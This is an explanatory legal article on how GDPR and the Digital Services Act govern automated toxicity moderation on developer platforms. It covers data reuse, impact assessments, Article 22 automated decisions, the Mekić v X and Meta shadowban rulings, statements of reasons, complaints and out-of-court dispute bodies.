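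Article 19 GDPR also requires the platform to send corrections to everyone it gave the wrong information, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If it sent the project's maintainers or their moderation bot a notice that the contributor had broken the rules, it must send them the correction too.

A platform can be justified in storing a record longer if it is correct. The DSA requires online platforms to suspend, after a warning, users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, and a platform cannot do that without keeping records of earlier cases. A single strike for rudeness becomes less useful with time, and one from five years ago should probably not affect how the platform treats a developer today.

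### Reusing moderated comments to train the next classifier

The restored comment would make good training data because the classifier got it wrong and a reviewer knows why. But improving the classifier is a separate purpose from deciding whether to hide a comment. Under Article 6(4) GDPR, a platform that wants to reuse data for a new purpose generally has to consider how closely the two purposes are related, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for people and the available safeguards.

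The two purposes are closely related, which helps, but the platform still needs to justify using the records for training. Bird & Bird's *The ICO publishes long awaited content moderation guidance* reports that, according to the ICO, services cannot rely on their contracts with users as the basis for improving their moderation systems. The most likely ground is therefore legitimate interests, with an assessment that covers training specifically.

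The platform would have trouble showing that it needs every comment. Researchers trained ToxiCR and ToxiShield's filter on fewer than 40,000 comments each. A large platform could draw a sample of that size and remove the usernames. For a known mistake, such as flagging "kill the child process", staff could write similar sentences and leave out the contributor's comment. Invented examples are less useful for mistakes that few people would think to test for, such as flagging a font called "nerd-font".

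Leaving every sensitive comment, such as one that mentions blindness or being gay, out of the training data would protect the people who wrote them. But the next classifier might then treat ordinary mentions as suspicious because it was trained on so few. Including a small set of comments that their writers clearly made public and a person has checked seems a reasonable compromise.

The platform should also avoid treating every unchallenged flag as a correct label for training, because the next classifier will learn the old one's mistakes about people who didn't complain. If someone objects to the use of their comment, the platform can easily delete it from the training set, but it may have to retrain a finished model to remove the comment's influence. A classifier that returns only a number is less likely to reveal the comment than a model that writes text.

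### When the platform needs an impact assessment

A data protection impact assessment is a written analysis that a controller must complete before using personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. In its draft, the EDPB said that action against illegal content is likely to meet several of the criteria that indicate an assessment is needed, including scoring, systematic monitoring and automated decisions with significant effects. Under the older guidelines it cited, meeting two criteria is enough in most cases. A large platform that scores every public comment for toxicity would therefore almost certainly need an assessment, even if the comments it looks for are lawful.

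The EDPB says in its final guidelines that an assessment is likely to be mandatory for very large platforms that identify systemic risks. According to Simmons & Simmons' *UK ICO publishes guidance for platforms when moderating online content*, the ICO requires one before content moderation begins, partly because moderation is likely to involve new technology. The need is less clear for a small European forum that only sends private reminders and deletes every score immediately.

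Article 35 GDPR requires the assessment to describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people and set out measures against them. In the running example, the platform would describe what happens to a comment from the text box to the case file, listing each record, who can open it and when the platform deletes it. It would then explain why user reports are not enough and whether the model needs the username, with reasons. The ICO lets British services use the same document as their legitimate interests assessment.

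The section on risks should include error rates for the platform's own comments, by type of project and, where possible, by whether people write in their first language. The platform should also consider what would happen if a list of "toxic" developers leaked to employers.

The platform's measures might include sending only a reminder at a score of 0.80, having a person decide whether to hide a comment, and never suspending an account on a score alone. The GDPR also requires the platform to consult its data protection officer, if it has one, and to seek the views of the people affected where appropriate. Maintainers of game projects, for example, could tell the platform early that their contributors don't mind swearing.

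If a high risk remains despite these measures, Article 36 requires the platform to consult the data protection authority before it starts. A plan to suspend accounts automatically, based on flags that are right only 21% of the time, would probably carry such a risk. The platform must also review the assessment when the risk changes, for example if it lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 or installs a new model.

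## Decisions made by software alone, and the right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about people in which no human takes a meaningful part, and a platform that lets a classifier suspend accounts by itself has to comply with it. The rule does not cover most automated moderation because the effects are too small, but it probably covers a suspension that causes someone to lose paid work. Where the rule applies, the platform must qualify for one of three exceptions, and the user can demand an explanation and, in most cases, a human review.

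Courts have rarely applied the rule to moderation. The most complete example is the case of Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic whose X account was hard to find for five days in October 2023. Litigation over this was still going on in 2026.

### When Article 22 applies

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice reads this right as a prohibition. In *SCHUFA* (2023, case C-634/21) it held that a company can breach Article 22 even if the person never invoked the right, so a contributor is still protected if they don't object before a classifier closes their account.

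The prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is made solely by automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. If one is missing, the rest of the GDPR still applies.

The question in *SCHUFA* was whether calculating a score is a decision, as hiding a comment plainly is. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

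The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when making, performing or ending a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court also worried that people would lose protection if only the bank were treated as having made a decision, because only the bank would then have to explain it, and it did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

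If a platform's own system hides every comment that scores above 0.80, the automated decision is clear without *SCHUFA*. The judgment matters more when one organisation sells ratings to another. Suppose a company rates each contributor's conduct from their comments across many projects, and maintainers close pull requests from anyone rated below 40. If the maintainers nearly always follow the rating and the effect on the contributor is serious enough, the company may itself have made an automated decision. This is uncertain because *SCHUFA* concerned contracts, and a volunteer's pull request usually doesn't involve one.

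A platform cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "confirm". Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on automated decisions, which the EDPB has endorsed, the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The same guidelines give the cancellation of a contract as an example of a legal effect. Closing an account permanently ends the user's contract with the platform, so it probably has a legal effect even if the user rarely logged in. Other effects have to be important enough to deserve attention. The factors in the guidelines are whether the decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its effect is lasting, and whether it could lead to exclusion or discrimination.

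### The three exceptions and their safeguards

Article 22(2) allows a solely automated decision with significant effects if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if European Union or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

A platform that relies on its contract with the user or on consent to make automated decisions must let the user obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

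Explicit consent to account suspensions by software alone has the same weaknesses as consent to scanning. It is also doubtful that the law authorises such suspensions, because the DSA's duty to disclose automated tools does not permit software to suspend people without human involvement.

The remaining exception is for decisions necessary for a contract. Platforms can argue that they receive too many comments for people to decide every case, and the Working Party accepted that large volumes can make routine human involvement impractical. But a developer platform only needs people to check the flags that could lead to a suspension, and toxicity is rare enough to make that practical. The argument is therefore much stronger for hiding comments than for suspensions, though hiding comments often falls outside Article 22 anyway.

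Article 22(4) adds a stricter rule for special category data. A platform may rely on such data for a solely automated decision with significant effects only if it has explicit consent or reasons of substantial public interest with a basis in law, and it also needs suitable safeguards. The EDPB's final guidelines recognise content moderation as such an interest, but in connection with reports of illegal content, and a platform would still need one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2). The guidelines offer little support for automatically suspending a developer who mentioned an illness in a rude but lawful comment.

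### Five days of reduced visibility on X

On 11 October 2023, Mekić posted a link to a Dutch news article about criticism of the EU's plan to scan private chats for child sexual abuse material. The post contained the word "kinderporno", Dutch for child pornography. X's detection system flagged the post as a possible breach of the platform's rules against child abuse and restricted his account.

Mekić's posts disappeared from search results and from the timelines of people who did not follow him, and his name no longer came up as a suggestion when others tried to mention him. This is a shadowban, a visibility restriction that the platform does not tell the user about. He learned of it when other users told him they could not find him.

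He asked X for his personal data on 13 October and added detailed questions two days later, including whether the company had made an automated decision and how he could challenge it. On 16 October a further review found that the restriction had been a mistake, and X lifted it without telling him. On 14 November X answered his request by pointing to parts of its privacy policy. He started court proceedings that month, and in a letter on 12 January 2024 X's lawyer finally identified the post that had triggered the restriction.

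X wrote in a November 2023 email that the system had safeguards intended to avoid restricting journalists and researchers. X described Mekić in court as a journalist with a doctoral project on automated decisions, so the safeguards had failed for someone they were meant to protect.

### The GDPR ruling of 4 July 2024

X argued that its system did not make automated decisions because people had set the detection parameters. The Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the city's district court, rejected this because no human took part in the decision to restrict Mekić's account. In the court's view, human involvement began only when someone with the power to change the restriction reviewed it using all the relevant data.

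If the court had accepted X's argument, Article 22 would cover almost nothing, since people choose the settings of nearly every classifier. A developer platform that sets its threshold at 0.80 after weeks of testing still leaves each decision to software.

The court also found that the restriction could significantly affect Mekić. He used the account to promote himself professionally, so reducing his reach affected his employment. The court added that the consequences would be serious if X linked him to child abuse and reported him to NCMEC, the American centre that collects reports of child abuse material. He might then face a criminal complaint in the United States and be unable to enter the country.

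The second reason is weaker than the first. X denied having reported Mekić, and the court rejected, for lack of evidence, the part of his request that asked what data X had shared with NCMEC. Yet it counted the risk of a report among the possible effects without evidence that X had made one. The first reason, professional harm, is also more likely to apply to developers.

The court did not decide whether Article 22 allowed the restriction. It accepted that X was responsible for protecting its platform but faulted how the company had informed Mekić. It said X should have told him about the restriction when it imposed it, explained the possible consequences and given him a chance to object. On this reading, the GDPR's information duties require a platform to notify a user when software makes a significant decision about them, as well as providing information in advance. Platforms usually think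 of these duties as something to deal with in a privacy policy.

Under Article 15, anyone can ask a controller for a copy of their personal data and for information about how it uses them. The controller normally has a month to reply. Rechtbank Amsterdam held that X could not answer Mekić's request by referring him to a privacy policy, because the policy described how X might use people's data, not what it had done with his. The court also required X to supply enough of the surrounding record for him to check whether the data were accurate and lawfully used.

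Mekić asked X for several records. X denied using reputation scores and labels, but he produced screenshots showing labels on accounts, and the court ordered disclosure. It also ordered X to disclose his entries in Guano, an internal system that lists every action taken on an account in chronological order. The court refused his request about "blacklists" because nothing showed that he was on one.

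X also suggested that he might want the data for articles about its systems. The court replied that people do not have to give reasons for an access request, and that a second motive does not make the request an abuse. It gave X one month to comply and set a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay. It said the penalty was necessary because X had not shown that it took its duties under the GDPR seriously.

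### The DSA ruling of 5 July 2024

Mekić had brought a second case through the European small claims procedure, a simplified process for cross-border claims of up to €5,000. He represented himself in both cases. The DSA already applied to X in October 2023 because the European Commission had designated it as a very large platform that April.

X argued that Article 17 of the DSA, which requires reasons for restricting "specific information", did not cover a restriction on a whole account. The small claims judge at the Court of Amsterdam (2024) rejected this argument because making an entire account less visible also makes each post in it less visible. The judge also found that X's size did not excuse the lack of a proper explanation, since the DSA imposes stricter duties on very large platforms.

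The judge nevertheless refused to declare that X had violated the DSA, because Mekić by then knew why X had restricted him and had not claimed any damage from the missing explanation. He did win his contract claim. He paid for a premium account, and X's terms let it withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason. The judge held that those terms were unfair to consumers and that X had no valid reason for the restriction, because the post was harmless. Mekić received $1.87, the part of his subscription that covered the restricted days.

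Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, called this the first damages award under the DSA. But the money was compensation for breach of contract, so the ruling doesn't establish what damages are due for a missing statement of reasons. The ruling also depends partly on Mekić being a paying customer. A developer with a free account could use the same reasoning about Article 17 but would have no subscription fee to recover.

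The judge also ordered X to give Mekić a contact point where he could reach the company quickly and not only through automated tools. X faced a penalty of €100 for each day it failed to do so, up to €100,000.

### What X had to disclose on appeal

X then released the notes from Guano but blacked out large parts of them, saying that full disclosure would reveal trade secrets about its moderation, spam filters and advertising system. According to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data or face daily* (2026), Mekić received only about 10% of the data X held on him.

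The daily penalty of €4,000, or about €1.46 million a year, led to a further dispute. Leiden University (2025), where Mekić was a doctoral candidate, reported in March 2025 that the two sides were in court again. Pinsent Masons reported that the district court upheld the penalty payments.

X also appealed against the access ruling. Irion, Leerssen and Metikos of the University of Amsterdam gave the appeal court an expert opinion, *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*, on the right of access and on whether the withheld information qualified as a trade secret.

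The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided the case on 14 April 2026. It read the unredacted notes and assessed X's claims section by section. Article 15(4) of the GDPR protects the rights of others, including trade secrets, but companies cannot use it to withhold all information from people. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) gives the results for each type of data.

| Information X had hidden | Result | The court's reasoning |
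|---|---|---|
| Moderation labels, such as "not suitable for work" | Disclose | X could not explain how showing them to this user would help anyone evade its systems |
| Labels from the advertising system | Disclose | They showed only a level of reliability and revealed nothing about how the system worked |
| Spam filter labels | Disclose | There were few, some were out of date, and X showed no concrete risk |
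| Account security data | Disclose | They added little to what Mekić already knew |
| Technical data | Disclose | X gave only general reasons for secrecy |
| Names of staff | Withhold | They are other people's personal data, and Mekić did not want them |
| Exact times of automated actions | Withhold, but give the day | They could show operators of bots how quickly X's systems react |

X succeeded in withholding information where it could explain what harm disclosing a particular item would cause. A developer platform in the same position could probably withhold the exact second its classifier flagged a comment. It would have much more trouble withholding the label "toxic" from the person it describes, since one user's label reveals very little about how a model works.

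The judgment does not change the law much. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet*, a letter to the Dutch parliament, state secretary for justice van Bruggen (2026) wrote that the court had applied Article 15 to a specific case and not reinterpreted it. She also read the judgment as showing that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances.

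Her letter also shows how much users have to do themselves. X had to comply immediately, but if it did not, Mekić would have to enforce the judgment through the civil courts. The Dutch consumer and markets authority had rejected his request for enforcement in March 2025, partly because he was already suing. Van Bruggen agreed that people should be able to use their right of access whatever their legal knowledge or means. Even with unusual legal knowledge, Mekić took two and a half years to obtain an appeal ruling on a five-day restriction.

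### The Ghent ruling against Meta

A month before the Amsterdam rulings, the Court of Appeal in Ghent reached a similar result in a very different case. Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian member of the European Parliament for the far-right party Vlaams Belang, sued Meta over restrictions on his Facebook page. Meta had removed several of his posts, citing hate speech among other reasons, and from February 2021 it showed the page's unpaid posts to fewer people.

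Meta called this a "restriction" and Vandendriessche called it a shadowban. The court treated the words as synonyms, according to the English translation of its 2022 interim judgment published in *Shadowbanning Unveiled* (Taimur, van Den Bosch and De Hert, 2024). While the case continued, the court ordered Meta to lift the shadowban or pay €1,000 an hour.

In its final judgment of 3 June 2024, the court found that, with one exception, Meta had not shown any human involvement in its sanctions. Stolle (2024) explains in *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* that the court considered the effect of each type of measure on Vandendriessche. Removing individual posts and placing warnings on the page did not affect him significantly, but the shadowban did, because it limited his ability to spread his message and a politician depends on reaching people.

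The Ghent court went further than the Amsterdam court by also considering whether Meta could use an exception. According to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, the Ghent court accepted the contract exception because Facebook's terms oblige Meta to keep the service safe for all users, including Vandendriessche. But Meta had not provided the safeguards this exception requires. No human had been involved in imposing the shadowban, and Vandendriessche had no way to contest it.

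Platforms should be cautious about arguing that moderation is necessary for their contract with a user because it keeps other people safe from that user's posts. The purpose is worthwhile, but it would have trouble passing the strict necessity test in *Meta Platforms*, which looks at what the contract provides for that user. The Court of Justice has not decided whether the contract exception covers moderation.

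The court also held that Meta's privacy policy was inadequate because it mentioned "automated processing" without explaining that software made decisions, how it made them or what their consequences were. According to Stolle, this made even the removal of the individual posts unlawful, although most of them broke Facebook's rules. That part of the ruling is hard to reconcile with the GDPR, because the duty in Article 13(2)(f) refers to the automated decisions covered by Article 22, and the court had just found that removing the posts was not significant enough to be one.

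The court ordered Meta to pay €27,279 for the advertising Vandendriessche bought to reach his own followers and €500 for damage to his reputation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued ruling regarding lawsuit alleging unlawful shadow ban on Facebook*. The shadowban had not applied to paid advertising, and the court remarked that this gave the impression that Meta chose sanctions that cost it nothing and even brought in money.

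The large difference between this award and Mekić's $1.87 comes mostly from what each man could prove. Vandendriessche could show invoices for advertisements and a restriction that lasted until the end of 2021. He also claimed that the shadowban continued after that, citing figures that showed his reach was still below its 2020 level. The court was not convinced, because in 2021 Meta had changed how it distributed posts across the whole platform. A developer who suspects a shadowban would face the same difficulty, since a drop in replies can have many causes and only the platform has the records.

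### Four moderation decisions

Suppose a classifier hides the comment "kill the child process, this hack is stupid" and the platform restores it an hour later. The software made the decision alone, but Article 22 almost certainly does not apply, because an hour's delay in a technical discussion rarely matters to the author. The Ghent ruling supports this, since it found that even the permanent removal of several posts did not significantly affect a politician. Article 22 could conceivably apply if, for instance, the comment was a bid for paid work and bidding closed during that hour.

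The answer is less clear if a moderation bot bars the contributor from only one project. Most people can take their unpaid work elsewhere, and a ban from a small library they used once would have little effect on them. A ban would affect them more if their employer pays them to maintain a feature in that project, or if the project dominates their field and recruiters look for contributions to it. The length of the ban also matters. A bot cannot distinguish between these cases, so a project that uses one would do well to limit automatic bans to a day or so and leave longer ones to a maintainer.

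Article 22 very probably covers a suspension that cuts someone off from paid work. In Mekić's case, the court found five days of reduced visibility on X significant because he used the account professionally, even though he could still post and read everything. A freelance developer who cannot open a client's repository or deliver a fix is much worse off. The ICO also treats a moderation decision as potentially significant if it affects a user's income. The platform would therefore need one of the three exceptions, and a three-week review would be a poor safeguard for a developer whose work is due within days.

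A decision is still solely automated if a human reviewer always accepts the software's score, so a platform cannot avoid these rules by adding such a reviewer. Under the guidelines on automated decisions, token involvement does not count as human involvement. *SCHUFA* supports the same conclusion, because a score that almost always determines the outcome is in substance the decision.

A high acceptance rate does not prove that the reviewer is inattentive. A careful reviewer will accept nearly all of a classifier's flags if 98% of them are right. But if only 21% are right, as in the earlier example, a reviewer who accepts them all is mostly approving mistakes. The platform should therefore compare the acceptance rate with the classifier's separately measured precision. It could also add to the queue some flagged comments that are known to be harmless and check whether reviewers reject the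 flags.

To consider "all the relevant data", reviewers also need to see the thread and who wrote the code, and they need enough time to consider both. Someone who sees only the comment and the number 0.87 cannot know that the contributor wrote the hack.

### What a useful explanation contains

When a decision falls under Article 22, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h). The Court of Justice explained this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer wanted to know how the check had produced that result.

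The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be enough, because most people could not use either to challenge the decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

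Even if the company called its method a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the interests case by case. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach a year later when it read X's unredacted notes.

Suppose a platform suspends the contributor's account automatically because of the comment about the hack. "Our systems detected a possible violation of our policies" would fail the test, because it says nothing about what the system did. The platform could instead write something like this:

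> Our software scans comments for insults and suspended your account for seven days because of your comment on Tuesday. It used only the words of that comment. The word "stupid" made the most difference, and without it the software would not have suspended you. The software had no information about who wrote the code you were criticising. Nobody has reviewed the decision yet, but you can ask for a person to review it by replying to this message.

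The contributor can see at once that they should argue they wrote the code themselves. The message would be useful to someone who knows nothing about machine learning, and it does not reveal the threshold or the model's design.

This kind of explanation does not require a platform to explain how the whole neural network works, which platforms sometimes say they cannot do. The platform can delete "stupid" from the comment, run the classifier again and check whether the new score is still above the threshold. The test shows how removing the word changes the result for that comment, but not why the model treats the word as it does. The platform must run the test on the version of the model that made the decision, because a newer version may give a different score.

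An explanation should also mention any other data that influenced the result. If the software suspended the contributor partly because of two earlier strikes, telling them only about the word "stupid" would be misleading. They might successfully contest the decision about the comment and still not know that an old mistake was counting against them. Meta said in the Ghent case that it had based the shadowban on several factors, including the number and seriousness of the strikes. A user would need to know which strikes counted to contest them.

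The right to have the logic explained applies only to significant decisions, at least under a natural reading of Article 15(1)(h). A contributor whose comment disappeared for an hour can still use the rest of Article 15 to obtain the score of 0.87, the label and any notes the platform kept about them. Whether they also receive reasons depends on the DSA. A platform that finds this distinction awkward to administer could give everyone the same short explanation, since most of the work is in building the system that writes it.

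### Looser rules in Britain and a proposed change in the EU

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. Under the old rule, a British platform needed one of the three exceptions before software could make a significant decision alone. Now it can generally rely on any legal ground, including legitimate interests, as long as it provides safeguards. It must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

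A platform could therefore automatically suspend a developer in Leeds on the basis of its legitimate interests, while the same suspension in Lyon would need a contract, a law or explicit consent. The practical difference is smaller than this suggests, because platforms will have to offer much the same safeguards in both places if the EU courts follow Ghent and accept the contract exception. X's treatment of Mekić would fail under either system, because X told him nothing and gave him no way to reach a human who could help.

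The British law still applies the stricter rules if a decision is based even partly on special category data, which could include a user's comment about their own disability. A platform also can't make significant decisions by software alone if it relies on one of the "recognised" legitimate interests, such as detecting crime. It needs another legal ground to let software alone suspend a user for a criminal threat.

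The new articles define a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement" and require controllers to consider how far profiling determined the result. This fits the moderation advice that the ICO first published in 2024 under the old rules. The ICO expects reviewers to have real influence over the outcome and warns against simply deferring to the software's recommendations.

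The European Commission proposed its own change to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Union's digital laws. The revision would replace the wording on a right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed in the three situations that are now exceptions. Under the proposal, a decision could also be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

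At present, automatic suspensions are open to the objection that the platform could have asked a person to review the flag. Under the proposal, that objection alone would no longer rule out the contract exception. The platform would still have to offer human review afterwards and show that the decision was necessary for the contract. Necessity is the weak point in the Ghent court's reasoning. The proposal's recitals add that a controller with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive one. A platform should therefore not close an account automatically if a temporary limit on posting would stop the abuse just as well.

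The Omnibus would also let controllers refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. X hinted at this kind of argument when it pointed out that Mekić might write about its systems, but the Amsterdam court dismissed it. Under the proposal, a company would still have to show that it had reasonable grounds for refusing. But journalists and researchers often want their data for more than one reason, so they could expect more companies to make this argument.

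The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the amendments before they become law, and until then the existing Article 22 applies. The Dutch government is among those that want a simpler GDPR. In her June 2026 letter defending the right of access, van Bruggen told parliament that the governing coalition intended to work on revising the regulation at European level.

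## Reasons, complaints and appeals under the Digital Services Act

If the platform's software hides the contributor's comment and suspends their account for seven days, the DSA entitles the contributor to receive a written explanation, complain to the platform for free and have an outside body review the decision. These rights do not depend on whether the suspension is serious enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, and they also apply if a human moderator made the decision.

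### Which services owe these duties

The DSA exempts many small companies from the later stages of this procedure. The EU defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and a yearly turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million.

| Duty | Who owes it | Micro and small enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| Describe moderation in the terms and apply the rules fairly (Article 14) | Every intermediary | Bound |
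| Explain restrictions to the user (Article 17) | Every hosting service | Bound |
| Publish a yearly moderation report (Article 15) | Every intermediary | Exempt |
| Run a complaint system (Article 20) | Online platforms | Exempt |
| Take part in out-of-court disputes (Article 21) | Online platforms | Exempt |
| Send statements of reasons to the public database (Article 24) | Online platforms | Exempt |

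The exemptions do not cover a small company that runs a very large platform. A company that outgrows the limits generally has 12 months before the duties in the last three rows apply to it.

An exempt company's explanation has to list only the remedies that exist, and the only one might be a court.

### What the terms must disclose, and how platforms must apply them

Article 14 of the DSA requires a service's terms to describe, in plain language, the "policies, procedures, measures and tools" it uses for moderation, including algorithmic decision-making, human review and the rules of its complaint system. A developer platform could write that software scores every public comment for insults and threats, and that it can hide a comment or suspend an account for up to seven days without a person reviewing the decision first. A general statement such as "We use technology to keep our community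 safe" would not be enough.

Services must also tell users about significant changes to their terms. If a platform used to send only reminders and now lets its classifier suspend accounts, that is surely a significant change.

Article 14(4) requires a service to enforce its rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to the rights of everyone involved, including users' freedom of expression. This gives the contributor an argument they would not have under the contract alone. Even if "this hack is stupid" breaks a rule against insults, a week's suspension for one mild remark looks disproportionate when the service could have sent a reminder. Suspending people when most of the classifier's flags are wrong would also be hard to call diligent.

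Under Article 14(4), a platform must also consider the maintainers' rights, so the provision does not always favour the commenter. A platform that ignores repeated threats against a maintainer is not enforcing its rules diligently. Article 14(4) covers how a service applies its restrictions and does not expressly require the rules themselves to be proportionate, so a platform can probably still ban swearing altogether if it enforces the ban sensibly.

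### What a statement of reasons must contain

The platform must send the statement of reasons by the time the restriction takes effect, if it has the user's electronic contact details. It does not have to send one for deceptive bulk advertising.

Under Article 17(3), the statement must describe the restriction and, where relevant, how long it lasts and where it applies. It must give the facts behind the decision and disclose any automation used to find the comment or decide what to do about it. It must also identify the rule in the platform's terms or, for allegedly illegal content, the law on which the decision relies, and explain why the comment breaks it. The statement must also explain how to challenge the decision.

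A statement for the running example could be quite short:

> On 3 March we hid your comment "kill the child process, this hack is stupid" on pull request 412. We also suspended your account until 10 March. Both measures apply worldwide. Our software found the comment during a routine scan of public comments. Nobody had reported it. The software also decided on both measures, and no person has reviewed them. Rule 4 of our terms bans insults aimed at other people or their work. The software treated "this hack is stupid" as an insult to the person who wrote the code, without checking who that was. You can complain free of charge until 3 September, using the form linked below, and tell us why you disagree. A member of staff will decide your complaint. You can also go to a certified out-of-court dispute body or to a court.

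Many platforms' messages look more like this:

> We have suspended your account because your activity violated our Community Guidelines. We use a combination of technology and human review to keep everyone safe. If you think we made a mistake, you can appeal.

This second message would not satisfy Article 17. It doesn't identify the comment or the rule, or give the end date of the suspension. It describes the company's technology only in general terms, but the contributor is entitled to know how the company used software in this case. Article 17(4) requires enough detail for the user to challenge the decision effectively, and someone who posted forty comments that week would have to guess which one to defend.

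Article 17 also limits what the platform can disclose about other people. If a maintainer had reported the comment as illegal, the statement would have to mention the report where relevant, but could name the maintainer only where "strictly necessary". This matters on a small project, where the contributor may have to keep working with the maintainer.

Online platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to the Commission's Transparency Database, which opened in September 2023. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the database, describes many of the records as vague. Platforms often cite a breach of their terms without specifying which term, and they rarely fill in the field for a link to the rule. The database has no dedicated field for actions against accounts, so platforms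 must file a suspension under "other" and explain it in free text.

The message a user received may have been more specific than the database record. According to the European Commission, even platforms that already explained their decisions, such as Facebook and Instagram, now give users more information. But a company that had written down the exact rule for the user could easily copy it into the database, so the empty fields suggest that users may not have been told the exact rule.

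### The complaint to the platform

The contributor has at least six months from receiving the statement to complain. Here the complaint need only say, "I wrote this hack myself." Under Article 20(4), the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds to think that the comment did not break its terms, or shows that the contributor's conduct did not warrant the measure. The contributor could therefore admit to being rude and still contest the suspension.

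Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from making those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". A platform can use software to sort complaints or collect the surrounding discussion for a reviewer, but it cannot have a second classifier rescore the comment and reject the complaint without human involvement. The word "supervision" leaves some doubt about whether a person must read every complaint, but a rejection that no person considered would very likely count as solely automated.

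Staff who review developers' comments also need to know programming terms. A reviewer trained on social media posts might uphold a suspension over the phrase "kill the child process", but a programmer would quickly reverse it because the phrase means stopping a program that another program started.

The DSA requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" manner but sets no deadline. If the platform takes ten days to answer, the contributor will already have served the seven-day suspension. A successful complaint would still clear their record, but it would not undo a missed release. A platform could avoid this by answering complaints about short suspensions first, or by lifting the suspension while it considers the complaint, though the DSA does not expressly require either.

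A maintainer who reports a threat as illegal can use the same system if the platform leaves the threat up. The DSA also requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. This rule should not affect the subtitle developer who complains every time a classifier flags an ".ass" file, because those complaints are well founded.

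### How often complaints succeed

According to the European Commission, users have contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems since the DSA began to apply, and platforms have reversed 30% of them. The rate was higher in the second half of 2025, when very large platforms wholly or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they resolved, or 39%, as Maynard calculates from official data in *DSA appeals*. TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of the total. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not publish their outcomes.

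Neither percentage is the error rate of moderation as a whole, because only some users complain. In the earlier example, 1,988 of a classifier's 2,528 flags were wrong. Suppose the platform hides every flagged comment, and that one in ten wrongly flagged users complains, compared with one in twenty correctly flagged users. The platform would receive about 226 complaints, and a perfect reviewer would uphold 88% of them. About 1,789 acceptable comments would still be hidden because the users who posted them did not complain.

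A low reversal rate can be equally misleading, because it can result from either careful moderation or careless review of complaints. To tell which, a platform would have to recheck a random sample of its decisions, including those that nobody contested.

The Commission says that platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms. Some of the content they acted on may also have been illegal, because a platform can remove a threat under its terms without analysing the criminal law.

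### Taking the dispute to an outside body

Article 21 lets the contributor take the dispute to any suitable body that a national DSA regulator has certified as independent and expert. The article's wording does not require them to complain to the platform first, and they can go to court at any stage.

The procedure is free for the user or carries a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses does not have to cover the platform's costs unless they manifestly acted in bad faith. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a highly complex case, so this route is more useful against a permanent ban than against a seven-day suspension, which would probably end before the decision.

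Platforms must engage with the body in good faith, but it cannot impose a binding decision. Platforms must also publish how many of its decisions they carried out, which puts some pressure on them to comply.

According to the Commission, dispute bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* reports a larger overall system, with tens of thousands of eligible disputes and decisions at five bodies, covering more than a dozen platforms and all 27 member states.

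Courthouse News reports that Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026, of which over 12,000 were eligible. It had nine times as many eligible cases in March 2026 as in April 2025.

Suspended users have benefited much less from this than the totals suggest. The Appeals Centre says in Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up* that more than 5,000 of its eligible disputes that year were about account suspensions. By the end of March 2026, it had decided fewer than 150 of them, under 3%, on the basis of the case material. To judge a suspension, the centre asks the platform for the account's last moderated post, but it has seldom received one.

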